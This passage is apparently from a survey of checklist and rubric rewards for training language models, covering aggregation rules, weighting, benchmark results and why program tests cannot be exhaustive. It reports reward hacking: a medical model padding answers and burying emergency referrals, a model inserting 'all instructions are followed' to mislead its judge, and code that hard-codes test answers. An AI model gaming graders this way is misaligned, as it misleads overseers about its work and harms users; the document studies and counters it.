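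Short general lists can also help. On the RewardBench2 benchmark, Auto-Rubric's list raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 74.4% to 80.9%. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. Across four benchmarks, though, the judge averaged 84.6% with this list and 84.5% with one from Inverse Constitutional AI. It also did about as well with a list drawn from GPT-4's scores as with one drawn from human choices. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the judge had already learned most of the principles and the list only prompted it to apply them.

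Findeis and colleagues separated the effect of the list from what the judge had already learned. On ordinary human preferences, a judge with their list was only as accurate as a judge without one. They then reversed every label, so that the answer people had rejected counted as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one. The list had therefore captured information about the choices, which was hard to see when the judge already tended to agree with them.

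*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) reports more modest results from a larger test, which ran Inverse Constitutional AI with six models on three datasets. A judge following the principles predicted 64.5% of held-out choices, where guessing would get 50%. Rewriting weak principles using counterexamples raised this to 65.5%. A simple majority vote of the original principles, used in place of the judge, was 69.5% accurate on the training data but only 60.7% on new pairs, so some of the principles reflected chance patterns in the training data.

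The judge and the majority vote agreed on only 73% of pairs, even though they used the same principles. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the judge, which resolves conflicts between principles and can add criteria missing from the list. Different models also interpret the same principle differently.

No method could predict every choice, because people are inconsistent and disagree with one another. Movva and colleagues therefore compared their features with a reward model trained on the same preferences. They used AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the readable features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They missed the rest, even though it could be predicted from the same data.

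### What comparisons cannot reveal

Even a perfect method can only recover criteria on which the compared answers differed. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and an answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets. The difference between two scores is then

$$r_1-r_2=\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\big[R(s,a_1,c_j)-R(s,a_2,c_j)\big]$$

If both answers fail criterion $c_j$, the bracket is 0 and the weight $w_j$ drops out. The probability that the person chooses $a_1$ is then the same whether the criterion is worthless or the most important one on the list. More pairs of this kind don't help estimate $w_j$, because the bracket is 0 in all of them.

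In the warfarin example, neither answer includes a question about whether the user has already taken the ibuprofen, so the person's choice between them gives no evidence about whether an answer should include one. A model might still propose this criterion from its own knowledge, but testing it against this pair could neither confirm nor reject it. If every answer in the dataset had the same omission, Inverse Constitutional AI would discard the criterion as irrelevant.

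Movva and colleagues call the differences between answers in a dataset its "measurable preferences", and these depend heavily on how the dataset's creators produced the answers. Annotators for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's creators asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they discuss environmental issues.

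Dataset creators can reveal more criteria by deliberately varying the answers, but they have to know what to vary. If all the models share a fault, comparing their answers won't reveal it unless somebody thinks to include an answer without it. Pairs collected before training also miss faults that the policy develops later, so some methods make new comparisons during training.

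## How are many verdicts combined into one reward?

Different rules for combining the same verdicts can reverse the ranking of two imperfect answers, so the list of criteria alone doesn't determine which is better. Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C. A fever at that age needs medical assessment straight away, so the criterion that the answer tells the parent this is essential. The other three criteria cover home care.

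| Criterion | Weight | Referral answer | Home-care answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get the baby seen by a doctor now | 5 | yes | no |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 2 | no | yes |
| Suggests offering extra feeds | 2 | no | yes |
| Lists common causes of fever | 2 | no | yes |

The referral answer is a single sentence, but a parent who follows it does the right thing. The home-care answer is informative and dangerous.

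### The weighted sum

Under the weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues call *explicit aggregation*, the referral answer scores 5/11 (0.45) and the home-care answer scores 6/11 (0.55). The home-care answer scores higher because the minor criteria it meets outweigh the essential one it misses. This effect is called *compensation*. It can be ruled out only if the essential criterion's weight exceeds the total of all the others, which is harder to arrange as lists grow.

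Small changes in labelling can also change which answer scores higher. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand, giving 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones and 0.3 to optional ones. If the three home-care criteria are labelled "optional", the referral answer wins by 1.0 to 0.9, but it loses by 1.0 to 2.1 if they are labelled "important".

An answer that met all four criteria would score higher than both, but training would favour home care because some criteria are much easier to meet. Listing causes of fever takes knowledge the model already has, whereas recognising an emergency takes clinical reasoning that it may not do reliably. Suppose the model makes the referral in 10% of its answers and meets each home-care criterion in 50%. Its average reward is 3.5/11. If it learns to include the home-care advice every time, its average rises to 6.5/11 without making more referrals.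 To gain as much from referrals alone, it would have to make them in 70% of its answers.

### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether this happens in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on RubricHub's medical lists with a weighted sum. Its score on the HealthBench criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training lists, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on HealthBench's physician consensus criteria, which include whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

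The trained model's answers were about four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that conversation, including one about not burying the referral in text. A judge model scored the answers on both sets of criteria, but the drop doesn't seem to come from the criteria alone. Two judges that were given no criteria also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they had a clear preference.

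The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming an item from the list without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1 points that paraphrasing alone added.

### One overall score

The simplest alternative is to show the judge the whole list and ask for a single score, say from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this *implicit aggregation*. In the fever example, the judge could give the home-care answer a 2 because nothing makes up for the missing referral. But no formula guarantees this, and nobody can trace the score back to particular criteria.

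Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results this way. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but potentially brittle.

### Groups that must hold together

Another option is to put related criteria into groups and give credit only for complete groups. This is *conjunctive grouping*, and the remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, is based on it. A model sorts each list into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. In medicine these might be ruling out emergencies, investigating the cause and deciding what to do next. The reward is

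$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde w_k$ is the group's total weight.

Suppose one group combines the referral with taking the temperature (weight 7), and another combines extra feeds with common causes (weight 4). The home-care answer now scores 4/11, and the referral answer scores 0 because it completes neither group. No grouping of these four criteria would put the referral answer ahead, but this one changes the incentive to improve. Adding a referral to the home-care answer now raises its score by 7/11 instead of 5/11, and explaining how to take a temperature earns nothing without the referral.

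ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. This covers faults missing from the original list of criteria. Adding a needless high-risk test to an answer raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points but lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8.

The table gives the medical results for the 4-billion-parameter model. Scores for the trained models are averages over three runs.

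| Training reward | Conversation-specific criteria | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, answer limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the criteria without changing a word recovers about a third of the loss on the consensus criteria. Neither shorter answers nor heavier weights for critical criteria do much. (Critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the lists, so even after tripling they probably carried less than half the total weight.)

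ProRubric scores 10.8 points higher than the weighted sum but 17.3 points lower than the untrained model. A high score in one of its groups can offset a low score in another, so adding material still raises the reward, and its answers are about three times as long as the untrained model's. It also does no better here than one overall score, which is much simpler.

The gain doesn't seem to come from strictness. A version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group scored 36.3 on the consensus criteria, and one with everything in a single group scored 36.9. But with a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of GRPO's sets of sampled answers, so the policy could learn nothing from those sets.

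The lists can also be used to choose training examples rather than as a reward. A model trained to imitate the best of six answers, as scored on RubricHub's lists, reached 66.3 on the consensus criteria, well above the untrained model.

The effect of the weighted sum also varies by subject. On a similar test of whether answers are direct and relevant, training with it lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while using one overall score or grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2.

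### Gates and prerequisites

A gate protects an essential criterion more directly. Yu and colleagues set the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. The home-care answer then scores 0, and the referral answer keeps its 5/11. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, applies a similar rule to parts of a rubric. If an agent violates one strict criterion, the whole dimension containing that criterion gets a penalty score.

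A gate can eliminate the reward for a good answer because of one wrong verdict. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a softer rule. A model marks which criteria depend on others, and failing a prerequisite reduces the credit for the criteria that depend on it. Failing a strong prerequisite leaves 20% of that credit. If the referral is a strong prerequisite for the home-care advice, the home-care answer scores 0.2 × 6/11, or about 0.11.

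Lv and colleagues compared the rules on benchmarks in medicine, writing and law. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.4 after training with the weighted sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with the softer rule. So when the judge makes mistakes, training with hard gates can produce a worse model than training with the weighted sum, even though hard gates seem safer.

### Verdicts as evidence

The rules with explicit formulas so far all award points. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead treat the verdicts as evidence about one hidden number, the answer's quality $z$. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, adapts the statistics of exams, where questions differ in how hard they are and in how well they separate strong students from weak ones. The chance that an answer meets criterion $j$ is

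$$P_j(z)=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

The function $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The *difficulty* $b_j$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The *discrimination* $a_j$ controls how sharply that chance rises around that point. A small network, updated during training, predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and criterion. The reward is the quality $z$ that best fits all the verdicts, starting from the assumption that most answers have a quality near 0.

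This calculation doesn't use the weights 5, 2, 2 and 2. Suppose the referral criterion has difficulty 1, the home-care criteria have difficulty −1, every discrimination is 1, and quality has a variance of 1. The referral answer then gets a reward of about −0.75 and the home-care answer about 0.24, because failing three easy criteria is strong evidence of a poor answer. If the referral criterion's discrimination is 3 and the others' is 0.5, the referral answer gets the higher reward, about 0.88 compared with 0.39.

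The method assumes that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion, so all the criteria reflect one shared quality. This assumption is doubtful for lists like the one in the fever example, where a policy can get better at home-care advice while getting worse at referrals. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need several qualities instead of one.

*Rubric Response Theory* trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets and compared its method with ordinary GRPO on a weighted sum. With the new method, the share of criteria met was 1.7 percentage points higher on average, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on the hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science. With two other models, though, the average differences were −0.2 and +0.1, and each result comes from a single training run. The main measure counts criteria like those used in training. In *Scoring Higher,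 Answering Worse*, this kind of score rose while the medical answers got worse. It is somewhat reassuring that the new method produced shorter answers than the weighted sum in every comparison.

The same model can save money by choosing which criteria to check. The expected information from a verdict is

$$I_j(z)=a_j^2\,\frac{\phi(u)^2}{P_j(z)\,[1-P_j(z)]},\qquad u=a_j(z-b_j)$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. A verdict is most informative when the answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. At a 98% chance, it carries only about a fifth as much information. The method checks the most informative criterion for the current group of answers, updates its estimates of their quality, and repeats.

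When a selected half of the criteria was checked, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO's score with all of them checked. Checking a random half lowered ordinary GRPO's score by 2.3 points. In medicine and science, the selection roughly halved judging time and cut the total time per training step by about a quarter.

### Why a complete list would still need weights

Now suppose the feverish child is two years old, drinking normally and playing. An immediate trip to the doctor is no longer essential, and the parent mostly needs advice on home care. The same four criteria could apply to both children, but the criteria would need different weights for each, so even a complete list would leave open how to weight them.

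Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EcomWriteBench*, measured how much the choice of weights matters in online retail. They scored answers on a shared pool of 37 abilities and fitted the weights to choices made by people who work in the industry. Equal weights matched 82.5% of the choices. One fitted set of weights for all tasks matched 85.2%, separate weights for each category matched 87.1%, and separate weights for each task matched 89.0%. For instance, format mattered most in food-delivery recommendations, and style in user reviews. On tasks with no preference data, however, category weights were not significantly better than a single set. Methods that write a new list for every prompt rarely have preference data.

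Even suitable weights may not have the intended effect. Many judges return a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with such a judge, a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. If the judge averages 0.6 for answers that meet the referral criterion and 0.4 for those that don't, the weight of 5 has an effect of only 1. If the averages for temperature-taking are 0.95 and 0.05, the weight of 2 has an effect of 1.8.

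Rescaling the scores to remove this imbalance made the rankings worse, even when the correct verdicts were available. For one judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling also magnifies noise. Fan and colleagues got better results by capping extreme scores.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, estimate weights for each prompt without preference data. For every pair of criteria, they ask a model which matters more, then compute the weights that best fit the comparisons. With the same criteria and verdicts, scoring with these weights picked the better answer more often than scoring with equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking a model to assign all the weights at once helped less and sometimes hurt.

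Comparisons show which criterion matters more, but not by how much. Yang and colleagues choose the ratio of importance, $\alpha$, themselves. If the referral criterion is judged more important than each of the three home-care criteria, and those three are judged equal, the weights are $\alpha:1:1:1$. In their tests, accuracy changed little once $\alpha$ reached 2, but in the fever example the referral answer scores higher only if $\alpha$ is greater than 3.

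## How well does training on checklists work?

Training on checklists makes models better at meeting requirements that users state in their prompts, and it does so more reliably than training on a reward model or on a judge's overall impression. The gains are mostly a few percentage points. A good reward model can do better on open-ended requests. Also, many of the tests grade answers with checklists much like the ones used in training.

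### Following instructions

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* provides the cleanest comparison. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that could already follow instructions, and sampled two answers to each WildChat prompt. A 72-billion-parameter model scored both answers against the prompt's checklist. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion and trained on them with DPO.

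The researchers then repeated the training with four other ways of picking the better answer. Two used the reward models Skywork and ArmoRM. The third, UltraFeedback, had the 72-billion-parameter model rate four general qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness. In the fourth, the same model gave an overall score using almost the same prompt as the checklist method, but without the checklist.

Three of the five tests measure how well a model meets stated requirements. IFEval uses requirements that code can check, InFoBench measures the share of requirements met, and FollowBench's hard satisfaction rate counts only answers that meet every requirement. The other two, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, use general requests, and a judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4's. The AlpacaEval figures here are adjusted for answer length.

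| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

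Only the checklist improved all five scores. The researchers report relative gains of 5.4% on FollowBench, 6.9% on InFoBench and 6.4% on Arena-Hard, although the figures in their table work out to 7.7% for InFoBench. The last two rows are the best evidence for the method, because the judge's preferences made the model worse on every test without a checklist and better on every test with one. Copying the larger model's answers lowered InFoBench to 73.5 and Arena-Hard to 32.6, so the benefit doesn't come simply from exposure to a stronger model.

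The paper's title is too broad, though. Skywork did better than the checklist on both tests of general requests, and ArmoRM and UltraFeedback also did better on AlpacaEval. Checklists have a clear advantage only on prompts that include explicit requirements for the answer.

The largest gain on FollowBench was on "content" constraints, which narrow an open question. One example is a question about how economic data might affect interest rates, with the requirement that the answer consider inflation. Checklist training raised the share of these prompts on which the model met every constraint from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training with Skywork lowered it to 52.8%. The researchers suggest that checklist training teaches a model to attend to the whole instruction.

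They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Writing the lists from the instruction alone lowered the FollowBench score from 75.3 to 72.8 but hardly changed the InFoBench score. The FollowBench score was 73.8 with only the judge and 73.6 with only the checking programs. On content constraints, either one alone left the model slightly worse than before training, but using both produced the 6.4-point gain. This odd result suggests that some of these differences are noise.

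The method also seems to need a model that can already follow instructions. When the researchers applied it to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the model scored 51.7 on FollowBench, below the 55.8 from ordinary training on example conversations.

Grading takes far more computation than training. The judge scored each criterion 25 times to reduce noise, which took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, while the DPO training took about three hours. Scoring each criterion five times reduced the grading time to 40 hours with little loss on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

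### Medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues tested checklists on questions that require expert knowledge. They used GRPO to train the base version of Qwen2.5-7B separately on their medical and science collections, sampling 16 answers to each question. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. In their main baseline, it rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a checklist.

The best checklist method, which shows the judge the whole list and asks for one score, achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. Using the same four general criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, for every question did worse than using lists written for each question.

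The 31% figure overstates the benefit of the lists, because the model that wrote them had access to reference answers and the baseline judge did not. A smaller experiment separates the effect of the lists from the effect of the reference answers. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and answer | 23.9% |
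| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A list written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A list written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A list written by physicians | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounts for about two thirds of the gain from 23.9% to 35.9%. Turning that reference into a list adds the remaining 4.2 points, a relative gain of 13%, which is a fairer estimate of what the list contributes when a reference is available. Without a reference, the list adds 8.1 points.

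Most of that gain does not come from the knowledge of a stronger model that writes the lists. In a similar experiment without reference answers, lists written by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and lists written by a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters led to 31.9%. Even a small model's list seems to help the judge a great deal.

The size of the judge matters less than one might expect. The next table shows scores on the medical questions for models trained with different judges.

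| Judge | With lists | Without lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The smallest judge gained the most from the lists and the 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing, but there was no smooth trend with size. In a separate test, judges had to tell physician-approved answers from deliberately worsened versions. Lists made every judge more accurate and again helped small judges most.

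### Larger models and commercial developers

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) applied the approach to a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. The team trained one model on thousands of expert examples to write checklists and another to judge answers. The judge's agreement with human verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini. Maverick earned a reward of 1 only if its answer met every criterion.

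On the researchers' own benchmark, which has 1,645 conversations with expert-written criteria, the share of answers meeting every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. The score on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, rose from 37.4 to 40.3, while the score on IFEval stayed at about 90.

Yu and colleagues compared checklists with a harder baseline, rewards for a correct final answer. They trained a 30-billion-parameter vision model on three sets of questions about images and averaged its scores over 15 public benchmarks. The model scored 73.5 before this training, between 76.4 and 77.4 with rewards for correct answers, and between 77.7 and 78.2 with checklist rewards. Checklists can therefore help even when the final answer is checkable, probably because they also reward intermediate steps such as reading a chart correctly. On many of the benchmarks, performance with answer-only rewards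 levelled off or fell as training continued, but it stayed high for longer with checklist rewards.

Chen and colleagues also describe work by Mehta and colleagues, who trained models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters on expert-written criteria and found that the models also improved on unfamiliar agent tasks.

Some developers report using similar rewards to train their main models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes replacing conventional reward models with rubric-guided data for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy also acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. DeepSeek says this setup makes scoring robust with few human annotations, but the report doesn't separate the effect of the rubrics from that of training the judge.

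Kimi reports using rubrics in a related way to train its K2 model. Each simulated agent task had a rubric, which a judge used to select good training data. Kimi also combined checkable rewards with a rubric reward for which the model judged its own outputs.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find signs of rubric-like criteria in the reports on GLM-5 and Qwen3 too, but note that developers often document these practices only partially. GLM-5's criteria for chat include creativity and coherence, which sound more like general headings than a list written for one prompt. These reports show that developers find rubrics useful enough to adopt, but not how much rubrics improve a finished model.

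### Tests that resemble the training

A model trained on lists of criteria should do well on tests that grade answers with such lists, so the table separates these tests from the others. Gains for the first two studies are over the untrained model. Gains for Yu and colleagues are over answer-only rewards, and gains for Gunjal and colleagues are relative gains over a judge without a list.

| Study | Tests graded against listed requirements | Other tests |
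|---|---|---|
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | InFoBench +6.0 points, FollowBench +3.9 | Arena-Hard +3.3, IFEval +1.3, AlpacaEval +0.9 |
| He and colleagues | AdvancedIF +6.7 points, MultiChallenge +2.9 | IFEval +0.1 |
| Gunjal and colleagues | HealthBench up to 31% | GPQA-Diamond up to 7% |
| Yu and colleagues | none | 15 vision benchmarks, +0.8 to +1.7 points |

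In each study with both kinds of test, the largest gain is on a test graded against listed requirements. This is partly a good sign, since the lists are meant to teach models to meet requirements. IFEval also had little room for improvement in Meta's experiment. But if the training lists and the test lists omit the same thing, the score can't show that the model has got worse at it. The medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* improved on one set of HealthBench criteria while its score on another fell by half.

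Using the same judge for training and testing adds to the problem. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to reward answers in training and to grade HealthBench, so a policy that had learned the judge's quirks would also score higher on the test. Their baselines had the same advantage, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute scores. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem because its questions have known answers. The vision benchmarks mostly avoid it too, although Yu and colleagues chose which checkpoint of each model to report by its average score on those same benchmarks.

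### Why lists help

Judges make fewer mistakes on narrow questions, and the Spanish greeting from earlier is an example. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and the garbled string. When asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was a complete and accurate translation, the same judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled string 0. Chen and colleagues report that human graders also agreed with one another substantially more when they had a checklist.

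Checklists also avoid some meaningless distinctions. Skywork gave scores of 33.1 and 8.0 to two good sentences containing the word "dense", while the checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. Training on Skywork's preference would teach the policy a wording preference the user never asked for. This may help explain why Skywork's preferences led to a model that was worse at following instructions, even though Skywork is better than the checklist at predicting which answer people prefer, with 89.9% accuracy against 80.7% on a set of difficult chat comparisons.

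Partial credit is a less certain advantage. In principle it lets a model learn from near misses, but He and colleagues got better results without it. Training with an all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 when the reward was the fraction of criteria met. Before training, Maverick met every criterion in about half of the test conversations, so its sampled answers probably included enough successes to learn from. The benchmark is also scored all-or-nothing, which favours a reward of the same form. A weaker model on harder tasks would need partial credit more.

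People can also read a list and change it. During early training, Meta's model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge. The researchers added a criterion against such self-evaluation and another requiring a complete answer, and report that these solved the problem. Correcting a reward model usually requires collecting new preferences and retraining it.

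### Do more criteria help?

More criteria seem to help up to a point, but few experiments isolate the effect of their number. A model that Gunjal and colleagues trained on only the essential criteria scored 34.9%, and one trained on the full lists scored 37.2%. In their medical collection, about 2.4 of the 7.5 criteria per question are essential, so roughly tripling the length of a list may add a couple of points. Even that gain is uncertain, because removing the importance labels from the full lists raised the score by a similar amount, to 38.8%.

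RubricHub's models also improved when its creators added harder criteria, but the improvement could come from which criteria they added rather than how many.

Many training lists are still short. Yu and colleagues' lists average about three criteria. *MatrixReward* (2026) prompts for three to five, and *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) prompts for one to five. One likely reason is cost, since each criterion can require another call to the judge.

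Longer lists also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. The judge trained by Yu and colleagues gets 95.0% of individual criteria right but only 87.3% of whole lists, even though the lists are short. If its errors were independent, it would get every verdict right on a list of 30 criteria about 21% of the time ($0.95^{30}\approx0.21$). Under an all-or-nothing rule, a single wrong verdict can change the whole reward, while a weighted sum can tolerate a few. Adding criteria to cover more of the task can therefore make the reward less reliable.

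## Why can the test cases of a program not all be listed?

*RLAC* gives "all test cases for a nontrivial program" as its example of a list that nobody could finish, even though programming should be the best case for enumerative verification. Running a test, unlike asking a judge model, nearly always produces the right verdict.

The test cases cannot all be listed even for a very small program, such as a function `divide(a, b)` that divides one whole number by another and drops the remainder, so that `divide(17, 5)` returns 3. Both numbers are 64-bit integers, which run from $-2^{63}$ to $2^{63}-1$. In C the whole function is one line, `return a / b`, but on an ordinary PC it crashes in two cases. The first is when `b` is 0, because division by zero has no answer. The second is when `a` is $-2^{63}$ and `b` is −1, because the result should be $2^{63}$, one more than the largest number a 64-bit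 integer can hold.

### Too many, infinitely many, or undecidable

The list of inputs to `divide` is finite but far too long to write out. Each of the two numbers has $2^{64}$ possible values, so there are $2^{128}$ pairs. The table assumes a computer that runs a billion tests per second.

| Input | Number of possible inputs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit integer | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4 seconds |
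| One 64-bit integer | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| Two 64-bit integers | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

The last figure is nearly a trillion times the age of the universe. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* replies that this isn't strictly true. A function with few enough inputs can be tested on all of them, as the first row shows, and a passed test does show that the program is correct for the input tested.

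Other functions, like `fib(n)` earlier, have no finite list at all. A sorting function accepts lists of any length. (A real computer's memory puts a limit on the length, but the number of lists below that limit is still hopeless.)

Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits what a checker can determine by reading a program instead of running it on every input. The theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "sorts every list correctly". No procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has that property.

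No checker can always determine whether a program sorts correctly. Given any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts its input. This new program sorts correctly exactly when P stops, because it never reaches the sorting step if P runs forever. A checker that always worked for sorting could therefore also determine whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

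*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the Qwen team on rewards for coding models, cites Rice's theorem to support its view that a perfect verifier is unrealistic. The theorem supports this view less than it seems to, because it only rules out a checker that is right about *every* program. People can still prove that a particular program is correct, and a trainer could refuse to reward any program that comes without a proof. `divide` has finitely many inputs and every run ends, so the only obstacle to checking it completely is time.

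### What passed tests establish

To learn anything about the inputs that nobody tested, the tester has to choose tests at random. Suppose a program fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ independent random tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ passes and no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a clean run. The approximation is poor for very small $n$, so the table uses the exact formula.

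| Random tests passed | Failure rate is below | Chance of missing a fault that affects 1 input in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

If a function fails on one input in a thousand, a hundred random tests will miss the fault about nine times out of ten. A service that calls the function a million times a day will then have about a thousand failures a day.

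Random test inputs must also follow the distribution of inputs the program will actually receive. *Choosing Tests*, a set of university course notes, calls this distribution the operational profile. It compares software with the American Interstate highways, which engineers designed for travel between cities but commuters then filled every rush hour. Users of `divide` would divide by zero on the first day, but a tester who drew pairs uniformly at a billion per second would wait 585 years on average for the first division by zero.

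### Why the bound fails in training

The calculation assumes that somebody wrote the program first and then sampled the tests without regard to it. But when the tests are the reward, training selects programs because they pass those tests.

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 different programs for one task, each of which fails on its own random 5% of inputs, and the trainer runs the same 100 tests on all of them. Each program has a $0.95^{100}\approx0.59\%$ chance of passing every test, so about 59 of them do. The formula puts their failure rates below 3%, although all of them fail on 5% of inputs. Training then makes the policy more likely to write programs like these. In the extreme case, a program stores the 100 expected answers in a table, passes every test and fails on nearly all other inputs.

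Models do write such programs when prompted to. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a model look for wrong solutions that pass the tests of software tasks. One solution was supposed to rewrite database queries but was only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

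New tests drawn after training make the bound valid again. But if the trainer uses their results to choose between versions of the model, the bound becomes invalid again.

### Choosing tests well

Professional testers select tests rather than trying to list them all. The *Software Testing* chapter of SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering, treats the complete set of tests as infinite in practice and recommends selecting from it according to risk.

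Testers often group inputs that the program should treat alike, then test an example or two from each group and the values at its edges. For `divide`, a tester might try the smallest number, −1, 0, 1 and the largest number in each position. These 25 tests find both faults. One fault affects a single pair out of 3.4 × 10³⁸, so random testing would essentially never find it.

Another technique covers combinations of a few settings at a time. A program with ten settings and four options for each has about a million configurations, but around 30 well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of options. These tests find any fault that appears whenever two particular options are used together, but they can miss a fault that requires three.

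Both techniques are limited because the tester has to guess where the program might go wrong. A tester who had never heard of the $-2^{63}$ problem could reasonably put that case in a group called "negative divided by negative" and test −6 divided by −3 instead.

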